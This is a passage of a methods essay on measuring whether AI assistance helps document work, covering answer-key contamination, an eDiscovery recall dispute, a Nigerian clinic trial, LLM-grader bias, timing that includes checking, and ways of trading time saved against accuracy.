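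The tool and the answer key can come to share errors in several ways. If annotators see the AI's answer before giving their own, they may drift towards it. If an LLM drafts the key and experts only correct it, they may leave in mistakes they would not have made themselves. If the same person writes both the tool's prompt and the guidelines for the key, and misreads a rule or resolves an ambiguity in an unusual way, the tool and the key will both reflect that reading. Measuring agreement among the annotators won't reveal this problem, because they all follow the same guidelines.

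Ideally, experts should finish the answer key before they see any AI output, and someone else should write the prompt. If researchers later correct the key, they should also recheck questions on which the AI and the key agreed, because rechecking only the disagreements can raise the AI's score but never lower it.

### A disputed comparison in legal document review

In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that are relevant, or "responsive", to the other side's requests. The law firm Redgrave LLP compared two ways of finding them among 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. In one, a lawyer wrote prompts for aiR, an LLM tool made by the software company Relativity, and the tool then labelled every document by itself. In the other, 24 contract lawyers reviewed documents in an order suggested by Relativity's older machine-learning software. Keeling reports in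 *Results Are In* that the LLM method took about 18 hours of human work and the team's review took 1,123 hours.

An expert who had not seen the tool's results read a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 of them responsive. Measured against his judgments, the LLM tool found 87.7% of the responsive documents (its recall), and the team found 64.4%. Of the documents the tool selected, 28.6% were responsive (its precision), compared with 39.2% for the team.

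Cormack and Grossman (October 2026) reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* and concluded that the recall figures were not comparable. The team's figure counted a document only if the older software selected it and a contract lawyer then marked it responsive. The LLM tool's figure counted every document the tool selected, with no human decision afterwards. The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so no method could score much above 66% if they made the final decision.

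| Who makes the final decision | Recall of the LLM tool | Recall of the older software |
|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyers | 59.5% | 64.4% |
| The software alone | 87.7% | 97.2% |

The original analysis compared the LLM tool's figure in the bottom row with the older software's figure in the top row. Within either row, the LLM tool has no advantage.

The 97.2% recall was easier to reach because the older software had selected 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection. The precision and recall figures imply that the LLM tool selected only about 10,000. But Cormack and Grossman also compared the methods across different numbers of selected documents and found differences within the margin of sampling error. They developed some of the competing methods that do well in their analysis, while Keeling, whose firm ran the original study, published his account on Relativity's website.

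The result also depends on who decides which documents are relevant. The expert rejected 61% of the documents that the contract lawyers had marked responsive. Of all the documents that either he or they marked, both marked only 32%. Such low overlap is normal. In earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, overlap ranged from 16% to 35% between different professional reviewers, and from 60% to 81% when one expert judged the same documents twice. The team's low recall therefore partly reflects disagreement with one person's reading of a difficult standard. The LLM tool may have scored well because the lawyer who wrote its prompts happened to read the standard as the expert did. With only one team, one prompt writer and one expert, nobody can separate these differences in interpretation from the quality of the technology.

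The study also contains a real example of an answer key that shared the errors it was supposed to detect. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that the team's own quality check showed it had found 100% of the responsive documents. When a contract lawyer wrongly rejected a document, the error entered the software's training data, and the standard check could not detect it. The random sample with an outside expert showed that recall was 64%.

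After the blind review, the expert looked again at 151 documents that he had rejected but the LLM tool had selected, this time with the tool's reasons. He changed 10 to responsive. Keeling presents this as AI helping an expert catch what he had missed. Cameron objects that no second expert judged whether the changes were correct or the tool's reasons had merely persuaded him, and that nobody tested whether those reasons could also lead him to reject documents he had accepted. The published figures use the original 73 responsive documents. Because the second look covered only documents the tool had selected, adding the 10 would have raised the tool's recall from 64 out of 73 (88%) to 74 out of 83 (89%).

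The difference in working time is harder to dismiss, but it also depends on the final decision. At the original team's pace, contract lawyers would need about 250 to 330 hours to check the roughly 10,000 documents the LLM tool selected. This would reduce the time saving from 98% to about 70–76%, and the lawyers' rejections would lower recall.

### Three standards in two Nigerian clinics

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) judged the same AI feedback by three standards. At two outpatient clinics in the city of Kano, 21 community health workers examined patients and wrote care plans. An LLM commented on each plan, and the health worker could then revise it. This gave an unassisted and an assisted plan for each of 660 visits. For safety, a physician at the clinic independently examined and treated every patient, so neither plan determined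 the treatment.

The health workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of cases and said that the AI had helped them provide better care in 95%. The researchers then compared the plans using:

- **On-site physicians**, who had treated the same patients and rated both plans without being told which was which.
- **Laboratory tests** for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, offered to patients with relevant symptoms.
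- **Academic doctors**, who had more training but saw only the written notes and test results, for 59 selected patients.

| Standard | What it measured | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians | Plans with any error | 64.2% | 63.3% |
| Laboratory tests | Wrong or missing treatment for the three conditions | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| Academic doctors, 59 patients | Plans with any error | 63.4% | 47.6% |
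| On-site physicians, same 59 patients | Plans with any error | 93.2% | 89.6% |

Only the academic doctors saw a clear improvement in these measures. The on-site physicians found slightly fewer missing medications and care instructions, but also more useless tests. The laboratory results were also mixed. The AI feedback led health workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests, but they added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and only one test of each kind came back positive.

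The researchers chose these 59 patients because the on-site physicians had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently, so the 16-point improvement the academic doctors found is not an estimate for all patients. But both groups judged the same cases, so their standards can be compared. When asked which plan would do less harm, the academic doctors favoured the assisted one by about 25 percentage points, while the on-site physicians slightly favoured the unassisted one.

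Much of this disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI often recommended more treatment. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better. Or the on-site physicians may have known from talking to the patients that more treatment was unlikely to work or would not address the reason for their visit. The laboratory tests could not settle this because they did not cover blood pressure.

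The academic doctors also depended on the notes. A reviewer can judge whether a plan fits the written symptoms, but not whether the health worker missed a symptom or left it out. AI feedback that makes a plan fit the notes better may therefore impress the reviewer without helping the patient. This problem is serious when a document is only a partial account of a patient, but much smaller when the decision must be based on the file alone, as in the review of default judgments.

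The physicians' ratings had weaknesses too. The physicians guessed which plan was the assisted one better than chance, but adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results. They also rated the plan they saw first more harshly. Until late February 2025, a software error meant they always saw the unassisted plan first, so the researchers excluded those visits from the ratings. None of the three standards measured whether patients would have recovered faster.

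### AI graders

When a study produces more text than experts have time to read, researchers may have an LLM grade it, usually against a reference answer or a rubric. They may also use an LLM as a second opinion. When Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the harm from each care plan, its ratings again showed only a small, statistically insignificant improvement from AI assistance, although it rated far more plans as harmful than the physicians did.

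To validate an AI grader, researchers have people grade a random sample without seeing the AI's grades, then compare how well the AI agrees with people to how well people agree with one another. AI graders do very well at matching short answers to a reference. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports kappas of 0.93 and 0.97 between an AI grader and two people on 400 answers, compared with 0.95 between the two people. Longer answers are harder for AI graders. On open exam questions graded with a rubric, *BLUEX v2* found a kappa of 0.82 between two people, but only 0.64 and 0.69 between the AI grader and each of them. Nagl's survey concludes that using a rubric written for the specific task improves AI graders' agreement with people more than anything else does.

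Checking that an AI grader agrees with people as well as they agree with each other is a weak test if people hardly agree. In the Gap experiment, *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, the AI grader agreed with human raters slightly better than they agreed with each other (0.56 against 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement). But it scored documents about 4.9 points higher than people did, on scales with maximums of 20 and 22. On the task where 68% of the AI's scores were the maximum, human raters gave an average of only 11.8 out of 20, so the AI's generous grading partly explains why scores had little room to improve.

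Other AI graders are too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests LLMs on questions about statutes, reports 88.3% agreement between an AI grader and people. But the AI rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, often because they were right but not specific enough, and accepted only 3% of the answers that people rejected. Measured accuracy would therefore be 62.1% with the AI grader, compared with 72.0% with human graders.

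Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction for this kind of bias. The true accuracy is

(*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1),

where *p* is the share of answers the AI marks correct, *q*₁ is the share of correct answers it recognises, and *q*₀ is the share of wrong answers it recognises. With 0.621, 0.85 and 0.968 for *p*, *q*₁ and *q*₀, the formula recovers the 72%. Researchers must estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁ from answers that people have also graded, which adds uncertainty. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a less accurate grader, getting a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide takes about 200 human-graded answers, however many answers the AI grades.

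Grading bias is most harmful in a trial when it differs between the assisted and unassisted groups. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two LLMs on biology questions with known answers. The AI graders distinguished right from wrong answers much better for one model than for the other. Applying the same correction to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

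Trials of AI assistance are especially prone to this problem, because assisted texts often contain an LLM's writing and may be longer. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises evidence that AI graders favour their own text, perhaps because it is familiar to them. In the Gap experiment, the grader gave longer documents higher scores, and adjusting for length reduced the measured difference between the two groups on one task by a third. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether an AI grader could replace a human reviewer of German legal answers. The grader passed on answers written by people but failed on those written by LLMs.

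Using several AI graders does not necessarily reveal where experts disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 LLMs marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. They all gave similar marks where the official grading rules were clear, but one examiner disagreed with the other two where the rules left room for interpretation. Most of the LLMs matched the majority, and none consistently reproduced the minority reading. Their agreement made the marking look far more certain than the examiners' disagreement warranted.

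A researcher who uses an AI grader in a trial should therefore have people grade samples from both groups and calculate the grader's error rates for each group separately. The Gap researchers compared their two groups and found no significant difference in the grader's bias, but they had only 48 human-graded documents per task, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Both groups also used AI, so the comparison could not show how the grader would score work done without AI.

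## Timing the work, including checking and correction

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses an example to show that measuring only completion time favors people who don't check their work. Two analysts must each write a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, which takes 90 minutes by hand. Both get a draft from an LLM. One compares it with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, accepts it without checking the figures and finishes in 6 minutes. The second analyst's brief still contains two wrong figures, which someone else will have to find and correct, or will rely on by mistake.

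### What the clock should cover

The clock should start when a person receives the task and stop when they hand over work they consider finished. For someone using AI, that includes:

- reading the task and the source documents
- writing prompts and uploading files
- waiting for the output
- checking the output against the sources
- correcting it, or redoing the task without it.

Any time that colleagues later spend repairing the document also belongs in the total.

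The unassisted group's time must include the same stages as the assisted group's where they apply, because leaving checking out of only one group's time would bias the comparison. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares the economic value of AI output with the energy used to produce it, includes these stages in its human comparisons. Its records for experts without AI cover setup, reading sources, doing the work and checking it. Its records for experts with AI cover setup, prompting, monitoring, waiting, review and correction.

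Waiting time is harder to count because people can do something else in the meantime. In METR's second developer experiment, some participants worked on unrelated tasks while an AI agent ran, and METR considers their reported times unreliable. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording both the elapsed time, which matters to a client with a deadline, and the minutes a person actively spent on the task, which matter to whoever pays the staff.

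### The expected time with AI

Suppose that a memo takes 60 minutes to write without AI. With AI, prompting and waiting take 2 minutes and checking takes 15. If 30% of the outputs are unusable and the writer has to start again, the expected time is

prompting and waiting + checking + chance of rejection × time to redo the task

= 2 + 15 + 0.3 × 60 = 35 minutes.

That is a saving of 42%. The writer spends 17 minutes on every output, usable or not, which is about 28% of the 60 minutes the work takes without AI. The saving therefore disappears if fewer than about 28% of outputs are usable, and it can't exceed 72% even if all of them are.

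Faster checking can therefore save as much time as a better model. Cutting the check from 15 minutes to 10, perhaps by showing the source of each claim, would reduce the expected time to 30 minutes. A better model would have to reduce the share of unusable outputs from 30% to about 22% to achieve the same result.

The formula also assumes that the writer redoes a rejected memo from scratch. If repairing it takes only 20 minutes, the expected time falls to 23 minutes.

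A more serious assumption is that checkers miss nothing. Lijo models checking as a search with the same chance of finding an error each minute. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, a 15-minute check catches 95% of errors and a 5-minute check catches 63%. In the memo example, the shorter check raises the time saved from 43% to 69%, but it also raises the share of finished memos that are unusable from 1.5% to 11%.

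### GDPval's calculation

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, used the same formula for 220 tasks from 44 occupations. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an output. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes to produce one. In blind comparisons, other experts preferred GPT-5's output to a human expert's 39% of the time, and the calculation treats every other output as a failure that the expert must redo. The expected time is

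4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

a saving of 11%. Without review and redoing, GPT-5 would seem 90 times as fast as the expert.

The researchers also considered an expert who keeps asking for new outputs until one is good enough.

| Model | Outputs preferred to the expert's | Effect on time, one try | Effect on time, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15% longer | More than twice as long |
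| o4-mini | 29.1% | 2% saved | 5% saved |
| o3 | 35.2% | 8% saved | 22% saved |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 11% saved | 28% saved |

With GPT-4o, the expert would review eight outputs on average before finding a good one. The models in the table are now old, and better ones should save more time. But as Lijo points out, review time limits the gain. An expert who spends 109 minutes reviewing every output cannot cut the total time by more than about 72%, however good the model is.

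The calculation combines separate measurements and does not time anyone working with AI. Some of its inputs probably make the saving look too small:

- **Review time.** The 109 minutes come from graders who were comparing at least two pieces of work on an unfamiliar task. Someone who already knows the task might review a single output faster.
- **Rejections.** An output can be worse than an expert's and still be usable. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing outputs, they called only about 29% bad or catastrophic. If experts had to redo only that share of the rejected outputs and could use the rest unchanged, the saving would be about 54%.

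Other features of the formula make the saving look too large. It leaves out the time needed to explain a task to the model, because GDPval's tasks come with full instructions. It also assumes that reviewers catch every bad output, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

### Logs, observation and self-reports

GDPval's two main times were recorded in different ways, and each way misses something. Software logged the review time, while experts reported from memory how long the tasks had taken them, and other professionals checked those reports.

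| Method | What it records well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Software logs | Start and finish times, messages and edits | Reading on paper, thinking and work in other programs |
| Observation or screen recording | How people divide their time between activities | Work away from the screen, and how people behave when nobody is watching |
| Self-reports | Work in any program or place | Details people forget, and time they misjudge |

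Chat logs can show that people check AI output, but not how long the checking takes. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that scientists had sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of requests, the scientists followed up on the output, for example by asking for clarification, a check or a revision. But a scientist who compares an answer with the original article may leave no trace in the chat.

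Estimating working time from messages requires further assumptions. METR (2026) did this for seven of its staff, using the messages they typed to a coding agent (software that uses an LLM to carry out programming tasks). The estimate left out work with other AI tools. It could also be wrong when one agent wrote messages to another, because these can look like messages from a person.

Screen recordings give more detail but take much longer to analyse. In METR's 2025 trial of software developers, researchers labelled 143 hours of recordings in steps of about ten seconds. In the usable recordings of work with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it.

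### What developers believed and what they did

The same trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, is the clearest test of whether people know how much time AI saves them. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI.

| | Effect of AI on time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% saved |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% saved |
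| Result of the trial | 19% longer |

The result was based on developers' own reports of how long they worked on each task, which the researchers compared between tasks done with and without AI. Screen recordings confirmed those reports. On the recorded tasks, AI made the work take 24% longer according to the developers' times and 25% longer according to the recordings.

The developers therefore reported accurately how long a task took but misjudged how long it would have taken without AI. A survey that asks workers how much time AI saves them requires the same guess. It is safer to ask how long each task took and to use random assignment for the comparison.

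The slowdown is uncertain because the study had only 16 developers. The published 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 39% increase in completion time. Lijo reanalysed the data with a method designed for small samples and got an interval that just includes zero. But the 20% saving that developers believed in lies well outside both intervals.

It is less clear why they were wrong. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for less time, but others noticed no difference in effort.

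This is evidence about self-reports rather than document work. The developers were changing large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Lawyers reading unfamiliar files might well save time with the same models.

The slowdown is also out of date. In METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025, ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). The true savings were probably larger, because of the tasks that developers held back.

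It is unclear whether newer tools have made people's estimates of the time saved more or less accurate. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, equivalent to a 67% time saving. Their estimates of the gain in value were lower, with medians suggesting that their work had become 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One possible reason is that AI leads people to do tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard, so the hours "saved" on those tasks are hours they would never have worked.

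METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Surveys generally report larger gains than experiments, but exaggeration does not explain the whole difference, because many of the surveys are more recent and cover better tools.

### Hours saved per week

Surveys of time saved can still show who believes they benefit. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT surveyed 637 scientists, who reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), this average includes only scientists who reported a net saving, so the average for all scientists would be lower. If a fifth of them saved nothing, for example, it would be about five and a half hours.

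Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 46% of survey respondents who saved time spent more than a quarter of the saving on checking AI output. For someone who saves seven hours before checking, a quarter is one and three-quarter hours. If the seven hours are what remains after checking, subtracting the checking time again would count it twice. A survey should therefore ask separately about hours saved before and after checking. Hall adds that recruitment through online panels may have attracted frequent AI users.

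Broader surveys find much smaller savings for most people. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 20,275 US workers. Only 33% used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

None of these surveys measured how long the same work takes without AI, and even people who have just used a tool can misjudge how much time it saved. In the Colorado trial, half of the adjudicators thought the tool saved time, but the measured saving was only 4 seconds per draft.

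### Time limits, unfinished tasks and skewed times

Trials often set a time limit, such as the ten minutes in the default-judgment study, which can make even accurately recorded times misleading. Suppose that three files would take 8, 12 and 18 minutes without AI, and that an AI tool would halve those times. With a ten-minute limit, the unassisted times become 8, 10 and 10 minutes, while the assisted times remain 4, 6 and 9. The measured saving in average time is then 32% instead of 50%. If the researchers drop the two unfinished files from the unassisted group, it falls to 21%.

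A pilot can help researchers choose a time limit that nearly everyone meets. If some tasks remain unfinished, researchers should report the number in each group. They can also use survival analysis, which treats a task left unfinished at ten minutes as one that takes more than ten minutes.

Researchers can also test extreme assumptions about the missing times. In METR's 2025 trial, 27 tasks had not gone through review by the end, so nobody knew how long any final corrections would take. METR first filled the gaps with averages. It then assumed an hour of corrections for the missing tasks in one group and none in the other, and then the reverse. The slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

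Task times are also usually skewed, with a few very long tasks. Among GDPval's full set of 1,320 tasks, the median time was 4 hours, the mean was 8.6 hours and the longest task took 605 hours. The choice of average can therefore change the result, as in this example with three tasks:

| | Without AI | With AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times | 10, 10 and 100 minutes | 12, 12 and 60 minutes | |
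| Total | 120 minutes | 84 minutes | 30% saved |
| Median | 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 20% longer |
| Average of logarithms, converted back to minutes | 21.5 minutes | 20.5 minutes | 5% saved |

The total time shows a manager how many staff hours the tool saves. The median describes a typical task, and logarithms give equal weight to the same percentage change on short and long tasks. METR used logarithms to estimate a 19% increase in task time, while Lijo calculates that total hours rose by 24% in the same data. Researchers should choose their main measure in advance and also report total hours.

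Participants also need a reason to work at a normal pace. People paid by the hour, as METR's developers were, gain nothing by finishing early and may spend the time that AI frees on extra polishing. The developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). A fixed payment per task gives people an incentive to skip checking, because they then earn more per hour. A bonus for accuracy weakens that incentive.

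### Time passed on to colleagues

A writer can also save time by leaving the checking to the reader. Researchers at BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and the Stanford Social Media Lab call the result "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but is unhelpful or wrong. Fortune (2025) reports that 40% of the 1,150 US employees the researchers surveyed had received workslop in the previous month, and that employees spent just under two hours dealing with each piece. On its website, BetterUp gives the sample size as 1,004 and says workers considered 15.4% of the work they received to be workslop.

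These figures show that many employees think they are repairing colleagues' AI-written work, but the figures are a poor measure of the time lost. Recipients had to guess whether AI had produced a document and remember how long they had spent on it. The survey also did not measure how much repair bad documents needed before LLMs. It asked about bad AI documents, so it does not show how much time good ones save their readers.

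METR's 2025 trial recorded how long developers spent on corrections after a colleague had reviewed their work. They spent an average of 15 minutes on tasks where they could use AI and 9 minutes on the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial did not measure whether the reviews themselves took longer when developers could use AI.

To measure how much time recipients spend, researchers could give colleagues documents from both groups, without saying which group each came from, and time them until the documents are ready to use. The total time saved also depends on the number of readers. If AI saves a writer 30 minutes but each reader needs 4 extra minutes, an office saves 18 minutes on a document with three readers but loses 10 minutes if the document has ten readers.

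## Weighing time against accuracy

When a tool makes work faster but less accurate, or slower but more accurate, researchers can leave readers to judge the trade-off, divide quality by time, set a limit on how far accuracy may fall, or assign a penalty to errors.

### Reporting both outcomes

The simplest approach is to publish both differences with their confidence intervals and plot them as a single point, with time saved on one axis and the change in accuracy on the other. Health economists have long plotted the cost and benefit of treatments this way. Black (1990), in *The CE Plane*, adds a line through the origin whose slope is the most a payer would spend for each unit of benefit. Treatments on one side of the line are worth buying. Lijo proposes the same plot for AI assistance, with minutes in place of money and errors in place of health outcomes. Readers who disagree about how much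 time saved would justify an extra error can then draw different lines through the same plot.

The plot should also show the uncertainty. Suppose a tool saves 20 minutes (95% confidence interval from 14 to 26) and changes accuracy by −1 percentage point (from −5 to +3). The tool almost certainly makes the work faster, but it could make it more or less accurate. Researchers can show this by resampling the participants many times and plotting the time and accuracy differences from each resample as a point. Resampling whole participants preserves any link between a person's speed and their accuracy.

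This approach reports both outcomes in full but doesn't provide an overall verdict, so people summarizing the study can emphasize whichever outcome looks better. If each outcome is tested at the usual 5% level, a tool that affects neither also has up to a 10% chance of appearing to change at least one. Researchers can avoid both problems by stating in advance that they will call the tool a success only if it passes a test on time and a test on accuracy.

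### Dividing quality by time

Suppose lawyers without AI spend 60 minutes on a memo and score 90 points out of 100, while lawyers with AI spend 36 minutes and score 81. Quality per minute rises from 1.5 points to 2.25, a productivity gain of 50%, although the memos got worse. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% for five of six legal tasks. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes that trial's measure as quality points per minute too.

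The calculation is reasonable when more work of slightly lower quality is worth more than less work of higher quality. For example, an archive that needs summaries of thousands of old files may well prefer five 81-point summaries to three 90-point ones if either set takes three hours.

A client who needs one memo receives an 81-point memo and does not benefit if the lawyer uses the time saved to write another for someone else. A 45-point memo written in 20 minutes would score just as many points per minute, and a 30-point memo written in 10 minutes would score more.

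The result also depends on which score counts as zero. If a memo below 75 points is worthless, only the points above 75 should count. The unassisted lawyers then produce 15 useful points in 60 minutes and the assisted lawyers 6 in 36 minutes. Assistance now lowers quality per minute by a third, from 0.25 to 0.17, whereas counting all the points showed a 50% gain. Most grading scales have no natural zero, so researchers who report quality per minute should explain why zero points means zero value.

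Researchers should also divide the group's average score by its average time. Averaging each person's ratio instead lets people who rush dominate the result. For example, someone who scores 90 in 60 minutes has a ratio of 1.5 points per minute and someone who scores 40 in 5 minutes has a ratio of 8, so their average ratio is 4.75. Dividing their average score of 65 by their average time of 32.5 minutes gives 2 points per minute.

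Paying participants for quality gives quality points a value in money. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), consultants, data analysts and managers earned $15 for each task that met a minimum grade and could earn a $15 bonus for better work. AI raised their earnings from $0.73 to $1.79 a minute. Work below the minimum earned nothing, which removed the incentive to hand in very poor work quickly. But a writer could lose at most $30 on a document, and a bad document can cost a client far more. The result of this trial did not depend on how quality was weighted against time, because AI also raised average quality by 18%.

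### Setting a margin for lost accuracy

In a non-inferiority test, researchers calculate the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy and check whether all of it lies above minus the margin, the largest loss they would accept. With a margin of 4 points, the possible results include these:

| Change in accuracy (95% confidence interval) | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|
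| −1 point (−5 to +3) | No | No |
| −1 point (−3 to +1) | No | Yes |
| −2 points (−3.5 to −0.5) | Yes, worse | Yes |
| −6 points (−9 to −3) | Yes, worse | No |

The first result misleads people because a press release could correctly say that the study found no significant difference, even though the data are compatible with a 5-point loss in accuracy. At around 88% accuracy, an interval this wide comes from about 500 independent answers per group. The narrower interval in the second row requires about 2,000 per group.

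In the third result, assisted work is worse than unassisted work, but the loss is small enough to accept, so the assisted work counts as "non-inferior" even though it is not as good. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US drug regulator's guidance, includes a similar case.

The verdict depends on the margin. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the European Union, advises researchers in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) to fix the margin before the trial and justify it by how much loss would matter to patients. If a trial of feasible size cannot rule out a loss that matters, the researchers should admit this instead of choosing a wider margin that they can meet.

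EMA also rejects the expectation of other advantages as a reason to widen the margin. In a trial of AI assistance, the obvious other advantage is saved time. Under the same rule, researchers would choose the accuracy margin as if the tool saved no time, test the time saving separately, and then weigh the two results against each other. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 37.6% time saving and non-inferior accuracy for a tool that searches patients' records.

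The FDA's guidance also limits the margin to the whole benefit of the existing treatment, because with a larger margin a new drug could pass while doing nothing. The same reasoning applies to document review. Suppose that 85% of claims meet a legal requirement and that reviewers without AI judge 88% of claims correctly. Someone who approved every claim without reading it would be right 85% of the time, so the reviewers' work adds only 3 percentage points of accuracy. Even with a 4-point margin, a tool that led reviewers to approve every claim could pass a large enough trial.

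Running a trial carelessly also makes non-inferiority easier to show. In an ordinary trial, noise tends to hide a benefit, so researchers who want to find one have a reason to be careful. In a non-inferiority trial, anything that makes the groups look more alike helps the tool pass. If the tool lowers accuracy by 4.5 points but random errors affect 8% of the answer key, the expected measured loss is only 3.8 points, which is inside the margin. Control participants who secretly use AI also shrink the measured loss. Drug researchers can add a placebo group to show that their trial could detect a difference. Researchers testing an AI tool could plant known errors in some of its output and check that participants' scores fall.

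A margin gives a clear result on accuracy but doesn't account for how much time the tool saves. A tool that saves 2% of the time has to meet the same accuracy standard as one that saves 60%.

### Pricing the errors

Suppose that a tool saves 20 minutes per task and a lawyer's time costs $120 an hour. The saving is worth $40. If accuracy falls by 4 percentage points, each task produces 0.04 extra errors on average, so the break-even cost of an error is

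value of time saved per task / extra errors per task = $40 / 0.04 = $1,000.

The tool saves money overall if an error costs less than $1,000, counting both the correction and any harm done before someone finds it. A tool that makes work slower but more accurate saves money overall if an error costs more than the break-even figure.

Lijo calculates the figure in minutes, which avoids having to choose a wage, and applies it to the consulting experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. On the task the researchers chose because AI handled it badly, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes but made 0.245 more errors per task, so the break-even figure is about 47 minutes per error. Using AI on this task made sense only if catching and undoing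 a wrong business recommendation took less than 47 minutes of a consultant's time.

The break-even cost of an error is unstable when the change in accuracy is close to zero. If the $40 saving comes with a 1-point fall in accuracy, the break-even cost is $4,000. If the confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from −5 to +3 points, the break-even cost could be as low as $800, or there could be none because the tool also improves accuracy. Choosing a plausible cost per error and calculating the tool's net value is easier. If an error costs $2,000, the net value per task is $20, with an interval from −$60 to +$100 before allowing for uncertainty in the time saved.

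The method requires error counts, but many studies report only grades. Of the published results Lijo reviewed, only this consulting task had both a trade-off and quality reported as an error rate. The physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues were slower and scored higher, but nobody can say what one point on the trial's scale is worth.

The person who saves time may not be the one harmed by the errors. If a court wrongly grants a default judgment, it saves a few minutes, but the debtor may lose part of their wages. A court that measured the harm from errors only by the staff time needed to correct them would greatly underestimate it.

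How long a person should spend checking also depends on how much time an uncaught error would waste. Suppose that finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it straight away takes 10 minutes, and an error that nobody catches wastes 600 minutes later. If a draft contains an error, each minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding it, which saves 590 minutes. In Lijo's model, the person should therefore stop when the chance that an uncaught error remains has fallen to 5 / 590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of the AI's drafts contain an error, reaching that point takes about 12 minutes. If a better AI makes errors in only 2% of drafts, it takes about 4 minutes.

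The finished documents are equally accurate in both cases, and the better model only saves time. A trial may therefore find no gain in accuracy from a better model because participants adjust their checking sensibly. Lijo has not tested this prediction on people, and the exact result depends on how quickly checking finds errors.

### Combined scores from psychology

Experimental psychologists have faced the same problem since long before LLMs, and they have invented several scores that combine speed and accuracy. The best known is the inverse efficiency score, which Townsend and Ashby proposed in 1978:

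inverse efficiency = average time on correct answers / share of answers correct.

A lower score is better. Bruyer and Brysbaert (2011), in *Combining Speed and Accuracy in Cognitive Psychology*, give the example of a person who takes 652 milliseconds on average and makes 5% errors, for a score of 652 / 0.95 = 686. If correct and wrong answers take equally long, the score is just quality per minute turned upside down, so it has the same weaknesses. Bruyer and Brysbaert hoped to recommend it but found further faults:

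- **Noise.** In data on 38,335 French words, how common a word is explained 33% of the variation in people's response times but only 12% of the variation in inverse efficiency.
- **Uneven penalties.** The score multiplies time by 1.1 at 90% accuracy, 1.4 at 70% and 1.7 at 60%, so the same loss of accuracy costs more when accuracy is already low. They advise against using it below 90%.
- **Trade-offs.** Townsend and Ashby themselves warned against using the score when faster answers are less accurate, which is when a researcher would most want a combined score.

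The balanced integration score puts speed and accuracy on the same scale before combining them. The Psychonomic Society's *How accurate does the tortoise have to be to beat the hare?* gives the formula as

balanced integration = *z*(share correct) − *z*(time),

where *z* is the number of standard deviations above the average of all observations. In simulations of people who differed only in how cautious they were, this score changed much less than inverse efficiency did, while still detecting real differences in ability.

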